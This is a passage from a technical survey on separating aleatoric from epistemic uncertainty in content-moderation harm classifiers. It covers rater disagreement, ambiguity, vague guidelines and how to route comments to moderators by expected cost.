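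Most modern harm classifiers start from a pretrained language model, and pretraining made the separation much worse in a test on image classifiers. De Jong and colleagues took three copies of a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to classify CIFAR-10 images. The epistemic estimates were tiny, perhaps because the copies shared so much of their training. The two estimates had correlations of 0.90 and 0.99 with the wrong cause, and the error score was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for an ensemble trained from scratch.

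Here the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, as it did in most of Wimmer and colleagues' experiments. Heiss and colleagues tested fine-tuned language models, which are closer to harm classifiers, and found that the aleatoric estimates did not consistently fall on six text tasks. The effect of training-set size seems to depend on the setup, so a platform would have to measure it on its own classifier.

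All of these results are averages over a whole dataset, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, but a moderator needs estimates that separate from one comment to the next. An experimenter could test for this by varying the two causes by topic: remove most of the training comments about religion, replace votes at random on comments about sport, do both for comments about immigration, and leave comments about food alone. If the estimates separate, a single classifier trained on this data should give high epistemic uncertainty for religion, high aleatoric uncertainty for sport, both for immigration and neither for food.

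### Questions with several right answers

Researchers often test uncertainty estimates for language models on questions with one right answer, which have no aleatoric uncertainty. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this makes estimating uncertainty much easier. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's prediction, so it measures how wrong the prediction is. This is close to what Alamri and colleagues call grounding.

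If only one answer is right, a model that splits its probability between answers must be partly wrong. If it gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and one of them is right, its prediction diverges from the true distribution by ln 2, or 0.693. Confident predictions can still be wrong, but not often if the model's average loss is low. Strong disagreement within an ensemble also implies substantial error, because it means high mutual information, which can't exceed total entropy.

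None of this holds when several answers are right. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction over K answers, one possible true distribution matches it exactly and another diverges from it by at least ln K. For a toxicity score of 0.5, the true share of raters who call the text toxic could be 0.5, with no error, or 1, with a divergence of 0.693. No formula can distinguish these cases using only the score.

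Ensembles provide more information than a single score, but they have a similar problem. If half the models give 0 and half give 1, mutual information is at its maximum, even when raters split evenly and the average prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. The proofs show that such failures are possible but don't show that they are common.

To find out how common they are, Tomov and colleagues built MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions), the datasets that Mukherjee and colleagues later used. One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. Wikipedia supports "heat" 31 times, "fuel" 32 times and "oxygen" 25 times, so the dataset treats 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 as the true probabilities. The table shows how often each estimate correctly ranked two questions by true epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would score 0.5, and the ranges cover six language models. Semantic entropy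 is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning.

| Estimate | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The ensemble went from one of the best methods to guessing. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimates ranked questions backwards.

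The weak point is the reference distribution. Wikipedia mentions fuel slightly more often than oxygen, but always answering "oxygen" does not mean a model lacks information about the fire triangle. Tomov and colleagues obtained similar distributions from other collections of text, which shows that the counts are stable but not that a model should match them. Harm data would allow a better test, because a classifier trained on soft labels should predict the share of raters who flag a comment.

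*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that language models' uncertainty scores are too high when a question has many valid answers, even for correct answers. The scores are too low when the question itself is unclear, because the model settles on one interpretation. A classifier might likewise give a confident score to a comment that is toxic on one reading and harmless on another, because it settles on one reading.

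### Adding a separate ambiguity signal

If ambiguity makes uncertainty scores worse at predicting errors, identifying ambiguous questions should improve the predictions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this with six uncertainty scores in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. The scores predicted errors better on unambiguous questions, so the researchers trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and weighted the two using a separate model's estimate of ambiguity.

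The table gives results for one language model, Qwen3-14B. The measure is 0 if rejecting the answers with the highest predicted risk of error works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it removes every wrong answer before any correct one. The "repeated prompting" score is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty by testing whether the model's answer changes when the prompt includes its earlier answers.

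| Dataset and score | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | Ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, repeated prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that ambiguity adds information that the uncertainty scores lack. The last column makes this less certain. If information about ambiguity caused the improvement, the labels should help at least as much as an estimate of them, but they gave a smaller gain for semantic entropy and none for repeated prompting on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the ambiguity model may also have learned to recognize difficult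 questions, which would help predict errors whether or not the questions were ambiguous. The TriviaQA labels may also be unreliable because they came from a language model.

On AmbigQA, where the labels came from people, they did improve the predictions, though modestly once all six scores were available. For harm classifiers, the equivalent would be an output trained on raters' disagreement, like the one in CREDENCE.

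### Is an exact split possible?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) conclude in *Position* that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "cannot be split exactly". They cite results like these, including the high correlations in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, which Kirchhof co-wrote, and give two conceptual arguments.

Researchers disagree about how to classify errors that occur because a model is too simple and that remain however much data it gets, as with Alamri and colleagues' narrow networks. Some call these errors aleatoric, because no model of that kind could avoid them. Others call them epistemic, because a more flexible model could. For example, a toxicity classifier that ignores word order has to give "you are smart, not stupid" and "you are stupid, not smart" the same score. Training it on more comments wouldn't fix this, but a model that uses word order could tell them apart.

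The other is the problem that comment A has illustrated from the start: when epistemic uncertainty is high, the aleatoric estimate is unreliable too.

Both arguments are sound, but they don't rule out every exact split. Fixing a definition, such as one based on the true distribution of votes from a given rater pool, resolves the dispute over simple models. Ahdritz and colleagues proved that, under that definition, a higher-order calibrated predictor gives the correct average split across all texts with the same output. A correct split still can't be guaranteed for each individual comment, especially when every training comment has only one vote.

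Others reply that many applications don't need an exact split. An ICLR Blogposts article recommends keeping the two terms as rough labels and choosing each estimator for a specific task. For example, a system that should abstain when it is unsure can first check whether an input is too far from the training data, and then check the classifier's confidence. Either check can stop the prediction, without anyone having to decide which one measures epistemic uncertainty.

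Mucsányi and colleagues' results support choosing a method by task. Evidential classifiers ranked their own errors best on ImageNet, but they were less accurate, so they lost this advantage when the measure was accuracy after abstaining on the most uncertain images. The best method also changed with the data, and on nine of the 13 tasks the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below 0.5 with the ranking on ImageNet. Rankings that change this much between two sets of photographs are a poor guide to which method will work best on toxic comments.

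How much separation a platform needs depends on what it does with the scores. Total uncertainty may be enough if the platform only holds back doubtful comments for review, and a correlation of 0.9 between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates isn't a problem then. But if it wants to treat comments like A differently from comments like B, the same correlation would send many sarcastic jabs to the labelling queue.

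## Telling thin data from a vague concept

Even if a classifier separated the two kinds of uncertainty perfectly, a moderator would not know why it was uncertain about a comment. A high aleatoric estimate would mean that raters disagree. They might disagree because the definition of harm is vague, but also because they hold different values, lack context, don't know the language, or make mistakes. A high epistemic estimate would mean that the model's prediction of how raters would vote is unreliable, but more data of the same kind might not help.

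### Why raters disagree

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, classified the likely reasons crowd workers disagreed about whether 2,574 tweets were offensive. The tweets, about Covid-19, US elections and Black Lives Matter, came from *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), for which five workers had labelled each one. A linguist chose the main reason for the disagreement over each tweet.

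| Main reason | Votes split 3–2 | Votes split 4–1 | Share of all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 703 | 66% |
| Ambiguity | 302 | 201 | 20% |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 | 14% |
| Careless work | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

Subjectivity includes swearing, threats and divisive topics. Ambiguity includes sarcasm, metaphor and wordplay. Missing information includes slang, unfamiliar dialects and remarks shown without the surrounding conversation.

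These are informed guesses. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that personal bias in this scheme is inferred from the text, for instance from a divisive topic, not from information about the raters. A second linguist agreed only moderately with the first on a sample of 200 tweets, with a kappa of 0.59 (kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha). About 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category.

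The scheme also has no category for a vague definition. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on online toxicity, lists unclear task descriptions as a cause of disagreement, alongside differences among raters, problems with the text and "true" randomness. Some of Sandri and colleagues' subjective cases may come from unclear task descriptions. For example, raters must rely on taste to judge whether a swear word aimed at nobody is offensive only if the instructions don't cover it.

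The count of careless votes is probably too low as well, because a linguist can recognise a mistake only when the right answer is obvious and may take a careless vote on a debatable tweet for an opinion. If each worker made a mistake 5% of the time, about 20% of the tweets that all five would otherwise have agreed on would get a 4–1 vote. The dataset's creators screened out unreliable workers, which would have reduced such errors.

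Raters' values measurably affect their ratings. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the five anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), and people who thought hate speech does more harm rated them as more racist (r = 0.53). The raters' race made less difference. Black participants gave the posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants 3.59.

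The raters who scored higher for racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black posts but stricter towards posts in African American English, so adjusting for each rater's overall strictness would not remove the disagreement. The dialect result is harder to interpret, because a rater who misreads the dialect and one who dislikes it can give the same rating.

Unfamiliar language can make a clear case look contested. Suppose 20% of raters recognize a coded insult in a comment and flag it, while the rest pass it. Two randomly chosen raters would then disagree 32% of the time. A classifier trained on many such votes would correctly learn that 20% of raters flag the comment, and would report aleatoric uncertainty, even though all the raters would agree if they knew the term.

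Experienced moderators disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Many of these cases involved trolling or brigading (a coordinated raid on a community), where the user's intent is hard to read. Intent is a fact about the user, so disputes over it come from missing information rather than a vague rule, even if nobody can get that information.

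### Epistemic uncertainty that more data cannot remove

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that enough data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small example in which no amount of the usual data removes it.

The example can be applied to harm classification with two kinds of comment. Ordinary jabs like comment B divide raters evenly, so each label is a fair coin flip. Comments with a certain coded term all get the same label, which depends on a hidden fact J, namely whether the term is an insult that every rater flags or an innocent phrase that nobody flags. The learner assigns each possibility a probability of one half. It is trained only on ordinary jabs and has to predict the label of a comment with the term.

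The labels on jabs are coin flips whether or not the term is an insult, so even a million of them give no information about J, and the best prediction for a comment with the term stays at 0.5. Someone who knew J could predict that comment's label with certainty, so the aleatoric part is zero. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and J, which stays at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however many jabs are labelled. A single labelled comment with the term is enough to determine J and reduce the epistemic part to zero.

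The pattern is the same when the labels are noisy. If 10% of the labels on the coded term contradict J, the epistemic part starts at 0.693 − h(0.1) = 0.368 nats. Adding more jabs doesn't change this value, but one labelled comment containing the term lowers it to 0.146 on average, and ten lower it to 0.006 or less.

The term may also be rare in the usual data rather than absent from it. If one comment in a million contains it, a random sample of 100,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the epistemic part falls only from 0.368 to about 0.35. Young shows that the number of random comments needed is inversely proportional to the term's frequency. A platform that knew the term could search for it, and ten comments found that way would help far more than 100,000 random ones.

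Young uses the noiseless example to prove that two common beliefs about epistemic uncertainty are inconsistent. The first is that it equals the mutual-information term, and the second is that it is the part that vanishes with more training data. By the mutual-information measure, all 0.693 nats are epistemic and the aleatoric part is zero. But more training data never reduces the 0.693 nats, so by the second belief they are aleatoric.

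Someone could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, from any source. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on what data someone can collect. The definition of epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the true label distribution survives the theorem, because it does not mention reducibility. The usual two categories become three:

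| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if the true distribution is known | The next vote on comment B |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the usual source | A phrase that appears in a few training comments |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | Comment A, whose coded term never appears in the training data |

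More of the usual data can even increase the epistemic part. Young proves that the value of an observation is the information it gives about J, minus the information it would still give about J to someone who already knew the label in question. When the usual data reveal nothing about J on their own, the first term is zero, so the value can't be positive. In a simulation with continuous measurements, the epistemic part rose by about a quarter, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, as the number of training examples went from 2 to 32.

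Young criticizes systems that respond to a high epistemic estimate by collecting more data of the usual kind. This objection does not apply to a platform that sends comment A for labelling, since that label comes from where the data are missing. But the platform has to choose the raters as carefully as the texts. If nobody in the usual pool knows the term, they will all call A harmless, and a thousand more of their votes will make the classifier more confident in that answer. It will then predict the pool's votes correctly, with almost no uncertainty of either kind. The platform instead needs labels from people who know the term, such as moderators from the community where it began.

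### What an ensemble reports in this example

High epistemic uncertainty can prompt a search for better data only if the model's estimate reflects it. Young shows that disagreement within an ensemble can be far too low or far too high, depending on how the models were trained.

The epistemic estimate is too low when training has a single best solution and every model finds it. Young demonstrated this by training ensembles of eight small networks on a stream of simulated problems, each with its own hidden fact and 10% noise. The best answer without knowing the hidden fact is 0.5, and all eight networks learned to give it. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, although the true value was 0.368 throughout. For comment A, the same failure would produce five predictions of 0.5, the pattern that was supposed to identify comment B.

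These networks were trained on thousands of problems, whereas a harm classifier is trained once on one dataset. Young considers the classifier closer to a second case, in which many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. In linear models with more weights than examples, training leaves some combinations of weights at their random starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is then α² times a quantity that depends only on the inputs, where α is the standard deviation of the starting values. The correct Bayesian variance is τ² times the same quantity, where τ is the standard deviation of the prior. If τ is 1, the ensemble understates the variance a hundredfold when α is 0.1 and overstates it a hundredfold when α is 10.

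This is an exact version of the toy classifier's problem from the section on ensembles. Real networks are not linear, and engineers stop training early, so the disagreement between real networks probably lies between the two cases. The size of the disagreement does not depend on how much is known about the coded term in either case.

A falling estimate is still informative if the estimator is sound. In Young's statistical test, a significant drop in the estimate as the usual data accumulate rules out the possibility that those data carry no information about J. The test requires knowing the possible states of the world in advance, as in a simulation. A flat estimate is inconclusive, because the data may be helping too slowly to notice.

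### Disagreement that new information removes

Uncertainty that counts as aleatoric can also be reducible. Suppose a slang term mocks one of two political parties, and the platform doesn't know which. Raters flag it only if it mocks their own party, and half of them belong to each. Even someone who knows the target can't predict the next vote better than chance, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty are aleatoric. If the platform learns the next rater's party, the vote depends only on the target, so the same 0.693 nats become epistemic and learning the target removes them. Young gives an abstract version of this example with three bits.

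*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that can be reduced by the available experiments, including asking the user a question. It points out that Hou and colleagues measured how much a language model's answers vary across clarifications of a question and called this variation aleatoric, even though they proposed reducing it by asking for clarification.

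Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, keep the name "aleatoric" for ambiguity but object to measuring it from answers. A model that lacks knowledge may give the same answer under two different readings, which hides the ambiguity, or different answers to two wordings of one reading, which makes a clear input look ambiguous. They instead generated possible readings of each input and measured only how much those readings varied. In tests on questions, pictures and database queries, this detected ambiguous inputs slightly better than methods that use answers (average AUROC 0.633 versus 0.609). For a harm classifier, the equivalent would be to list the sincere and sarcastic readings of a comment before scoring either.

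The preceding conversation often shows which reading is right. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) give the example of "Great argument!", posted on Wikipedia in reply to a comment that called someone "inherently stupid". They had two separate groups label the same 250 Wikipedia comments. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. Three people from each group judged each comment.

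The majority label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became harmless. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two panels of three annotators can reach different majorities on a borderline comment even when they see the same text. But the share of toxic comments also rose in a larger experiment, from 0.6% of 10,000 comments judged without context to 1.5% of another 10,000 judged with it.

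The added context changed labels but did not make raters agree more. Krippendorff's alpha, computed on 123 texts in the larger experiment, was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it. This fits the "Great argument!" example. Without the earlier comment, raters would probably agree that the remark is harmless, and a classifier trained on their votes would report little uncertainty of either kind. Missing context can therefore cause confident errors as well as split votes. More context may bring larger gains, but when Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed raters more of the conversation, the raters tended to ignore it.

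### Stricter guidelines

Detailed instructions had a much larger effect in an experiment on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply someone else's rules. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

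| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The rate at which two raters disagreed fell from 26% to 6% between the first and last rows. This rate is twice the aleatoric part of the variance split, so detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the aleatoric uncertainty without any change to the posts. The higher uncertainty would have been the correct output for a model trained on the first group's votes, even though most of it was reducible.

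The short definition did not help. Raters who received it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their own views. Many harm datasets, including Civil Comments, use definitions about as brief, so their raters have to rely mostly on their own judgment. Part of the aleatoric uncertainty that a classifier learns from such data therefore comes from the instructions.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar effect in political texts. After they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases for one task, agreement among three human coders rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were the researchers, who had already seen the texts and written the new rules, so part of the increase may come from familiarity. Agreement between the coders and most of the recent language models also rose, which familiarity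 doesn't explain as easily.

A sharper definition can settle a case by changing the concept. Suppose a platform adds a rule that sarcasm about someone's intelligence is toxic. Trained raters will now flag comment B almost every time, and a classifier retrained on their labels will give it a score near 1 with little uncertainty. Half of the platform's readers will still think the comment acceptable, but the classifier can't measure this disagreement because it is now about the choice of rule and no longer appears in the labels.

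In the extreme case, a platform could define a toxic comment as one that contains a word from a fixed list. Raters would agree perfectly, but the labels would no longer measure what most people mean by toxicity. Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a tension between reliability and validity, and argue that any codebook that is both usable and valid keeps some ambiguity. The right level of precision depends on the purpose. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) recommends choosing a definition for each task, and accepts that borderline cases are inevitable.

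Some platforms leave their rules open on purpose. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) write that overly specific policies can create loopholes, and that Reddit, where both work, prefers principles that can cover new situations. They compare the open area of a rule, where the same rule supports more than one decision, to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "penumbra".

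They also measured how much of this ambiguity disappears when the full rules are visible. A language model audited 37,286 moderation decisions from the community r/AskReddit and judged whether the rules could also have justified the opposite decision. It classified 18.2% of decisions as ambiguous when given only the rules' titles, 8.8% with short descriptions, and 7.4% with the full text, including examples and exceptions. Only the amount of detail changed, so the drop doesn't come from a new concept of what to remove. However, these figures rely on one model's judgments, and more text may make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

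### Finding unclear rules with language models

Several research groups now use disagreement among language models to find rules that need revision. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models apply the instructions from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the human coders as on texts that did not. This makes model disagreement useful for editing rules, but it is a problem for methods that treat such disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, because much of the disagreement on these texts reflected ambiguity that people also found in them.

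*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this signal to choose which remarks experts should label. Six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using an early set of instructions. Experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed most and explained their reasons, and a language model rewrote the instructions accordingly. With the new instructions, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that the experts had refined over six months. Asking experts questions about unclear rules gave 60.5%.

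Other projects work directly on rules for AI systems and online content. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, rewrote ambiguous principles for chatbots until a panel of models judged 5,000 conversations more consistently. *CoPE* (2025) had a language model reword a content policy without changing its meaning, labelled the same posts under both versions, and sent posts whose labels differed for manual review. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When they disagreed over whether a post was rude, one model cited the definition of rudeness more often, while the other more often cited the exceptions to it. An editor could fix this by stating whether the definition or the exceptions take priority.

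Better wording doesn't fix every disagreement. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts errors before anyone edits the instructions. The instructions stay the same if the model misapplied a clear rule or if people labelled similar texts inconsistently. They also stay the same if they lack the criterion that would separate two cases, because adding one means deciding what the concept covers. Comment B is in this last group until the platform decides whether sarcasm counts.

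If the models all miss a coded insult in comment A, they will agree on it, so nobody will review the rule or the comment. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out models that agree with people much less than people agree with one another, since such models may disagree only because they are weak. That check uses a sample of texts, so it would not show that a model doesn't know a term missing from the sample.

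### Matching the remedy to the cause

We can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, but not by looking at any single number. The table shows what each change tests and what to suspect if the uncertainty remains.

| Change | Cause it addresses | If the uncertainty persists |
|---|---|---|
| More texts from the usual source | Too few examples of a kind that the source contains | The source lacks such texts, the model can't tell them apart, or raters split over them |
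| More votes from the same pool | Chance results in small panels | The pool really is divided, for a reason the votes don't show |
| More context for raters | Missing information about the conversation | Raters understand the remark and still differ, or the missing fact, such as intent, isn't in the conversation |
| A sharper definition | Gaps in the rules | Raters misapply or resist the rule, the rule doesn't reach the case, or they lack facts they need to apply it |
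| Another rater pool | Unfamiliar language or different values | Both pools are divided internally, which points to context or the definition |

Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of a real split but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't lower the rate of careless errors in the vote share, so a platform has to find those in other ways, such as with test questions with known answers.

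If a second pool votes differently, the platform still has to find out whether its members know more or have different values. It could explain the coded term to the original raters and ask them again. If they now flag comment A, they had lacked information. If they understand the term and still find the comment acceptable, the pools differ in their values, and more information won't settle the disagreement.

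The changes can also interact. Context may reveal that a comment is sarcastic, which matters only if the definition covers sarcasm. A platform that tested context alone might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that context was irrelevant. It would have to test context together with a revised definition to see whether context helps.

### Why vagueness fits neither kind

Suppose a rater knows everything relevant about comment B, including the conversation and what its writer intended, and still can't say whether it is toxic. The next vote on B has aleatoric uncertainty because the platform picks the rater at random. But B's borderline status doesn't result from chance, so aleatoric uncertainty doesn't describe it.

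Whether the uncertainty is epistemic depends on a philosophical dispute about vague words. Epistemicists hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which we can't know. On their view, whether B is toxic is a hidden fact like Young's J, except that no data would reveal it. Many other philosophers deny that there is such a fact. Supervaluationists, for example, hold that a borderline statement is neither true nor false, because it is true on some acceptable ways of making the word precise and false on others. A classifier can't help settle the dispute, since the votes would be the same either way.

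Split votes are also a poor sign of vagueness. Two communities with precise but opposite rules will disagree about a comment that neither considers borderline. Raters may also all find a comment borderline and still vote the same way. Raters for Civil Comments could answer "hard to say", but the toxicity value is the share who called the comment toxic. If every rater chose "hard to say", the value would be 0, the same as for a plainly harmless comment.

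Keeping those answers separate would preserve some of the information otherwise lost, and asking the same people again a few weeks later would add more. Raters with firm but different values should mostly repeat their votes, while raters who find a comment borderline may change theirs. Careless raters would also change their votes, so the platform would need to include some clear comments for comparison.

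For statistics about a whole platform, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, which they get by counting every ambiguous text first as negative and then as positive. If 8% of comments are clearly toxic and another 10% are borderline, the toxic share is between 8% and 18%. A decision about what counts as toxic would narrow this range, but more votes would not.

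## Using the estimates to route content

A platform can leave a scored comment up, remove it automatically, send it to a person, collect more labels on similar comments, or let the classifier abstain. CREDENCE chose among such actions by whether each of its two estimates was above the median. Abstaining only postpones the choice, and the platform still needs a default because the comment is either visible or hidden in the meantime.

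### The expected-cost rule

The best action depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that leaving up a harmful comment costs 5 and removing a harmless one costs 1, the values in Yadav's main experiment. If p is the probability that a comment is harmful, leaving it up has an expected cost of 5p and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is cheaper when 5p > 1 − p, or p > 1/6. In general, the threshold is

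cost of wrongful removal / (cost of missed harm + cost of wrongful removal)

Human review adds a third option. Yadav gives it a flat cost of 0.5 and assumes that it settles the comment.

| Probability of harm | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Leave |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Leave or review |
| 0.167 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Review |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | Review |
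| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | Remove or review |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.10 | Remove |

Review reduces expected loss only when the probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.5, and it helps most at 1/6. At 0.5, where raters disagree most, it gives no reduction. This range depends on the loss assigned to review itself. If that loss is 0.2, review helps between 0.04 and 0.8. If it is 1, review never helps, because the expected loss from the better automatic action is at most 0.83.

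The rule requires a calibrated probability and a definition of harm. Yadav defines harm as the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so a comment that half the raters called toxic counts as half harmful.

The split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not affect this calculation, since the expected losses depend only on the average probability, but it matters when the platform can get more information. Suppose the platform thinks it equally likely that all informed raters would flag comment A, the coded insult, or that none would, and knows that raters split evenly over comment B, the sarcastic jab. Both comments have a probability of 0.5, and removing either one has an expected loss of 0.5. One informed label on A would show which action is right and reduce its expected loss to zero. If the coded term appears in 1,000 comments, that label reduces the total expected loss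 by 500. Another vote on B would not change the probability or the decision, so the expected loss would stay the same.

### Choosing comments for moderators

Early work on routing used a single score for total uncertainty. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the usual practice of sending moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores with sending those with the highest p(1 − p). This quantity is the total in the variance split and peaks at p = 0.5. It ranks comments in the same order as the expected-cost rule when both kinds of mistake have the same cost. With costs of 5 and 1, the best order would start with comments at p = 1/6.

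The classifiers were BERT models trained on about 200,000 Wikipedia discussion comments. They were also tested on a million comments from Civil Comments, to imitate use on a platform whose content differs from the training data. The five versions were a single network, a network with dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, a network designed to be less certain about inputs unlike its training data, and an ensemble of such networks. The simulated moderator always gave the correct label.

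Their main measure was review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. It determines how much review helps:

accuracy with review = accuracy without review + share reviewed × review efficiency

If a classifier is 92% accurate and moderators check 5% of comments, a review efficiency of 40% raises accuracy to 94%. Ranking by uncertainty instead of toxicity raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points at best, and the AUROC of the combined system by about 0.01. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the ranking this way raised the combined AUROC more than changing to any other model did.

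The advantage of ranking by uncertainty over ranking by toxicity depended on how many comments moderators could check. On Wikipedia, ranking by uncertainty caught more of the classifier's errors until moderators were checking about 15% of comments. On Civil Comments, it did so only up to about 2%. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute the crossover to false alarms, which were more common than missed harm and which moderators find once they work far enough down a toxicity ranking.

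They explained epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty at length but did not use them separately, so their queue would put A and B side by side if both scored 0.5.

### Combining distance and confidence

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, tried to catch both kinds of comment. They measured aleatoric uncertainty by how far the top class's probability fell below 1, and epistemic uncertainty by how far a text's internal representation lay from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance and two similar measures. Since these scores have different units, the method replaces each with its rank and then applies one of three rules:

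- If a text is close to the training data and the classifier is fairly confident, the text gets its aleatoric rank among familiar texts only, which keeps it low in the queue.
- If it is close to the training data but near the boundary between classes, it gets its aleatoric rank among all texts.
- Otherwise, it gets a weighted average of its aleatoric and epistemic ranks.

Suppose comment A scores 0.05, which gives it an aleatoric rank of 300 out of 1,000, but it is far from the training data and has an epistemic rank of 900. Weighting the two ranks equally gives a final rank of 600, so the comment moves up the queue. This works only if the network represents the comment's coded insult as unusual.

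The table shows results for ELECTRA, a language model similar in size to BERT, with the Mahalanobis distance. Each number is the sum of the errors that remain as the system hands over more texts. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Confidence only | Distance only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
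| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| Twitter | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 |
| Implicit Hate | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 |

The combination was best on four of the five datasets, but its lead over the better single score was always smaller than the standard deviation across five training runs. The bigger benefit is protection against choosing the wrong score, since distance alone was far better than confidence on ParaDetox and worse on Twitter. The Twitter result makes sense because Vazhentsev and colleagues built that test set from posts with high disagreement among raters. These posts are more contested than unfamiliar, so their distance from the training data is not very informative.

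Deep ensembles were usually the main alternative to the combined score. They did better on some datasets but took five times as long to run as a single network, while the combined score added less than 5% to the running time.

The gains were smallest where test texts were easiest to tell apart from training texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that most errors on such data come from unfamiliar texts, which distance already handles. But distance did much worse than confidence (4,693 against 3,529) on a set of Amazon reviews, where training and test texts differed most, which makes this explanation doubtful.

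The method also outputs a single number. That number may move both A and B up the moderators' queue, but a moderator can't tell from it why either one is there.

### Predicting disagreement with a coverage guarantee

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) separated two reasons for review in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*. Their network has one output for toxicity and another for disagreement among raters, defined as 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. Disagreement is 1 when raters split evenly and 0.4 when 80% of them agree.

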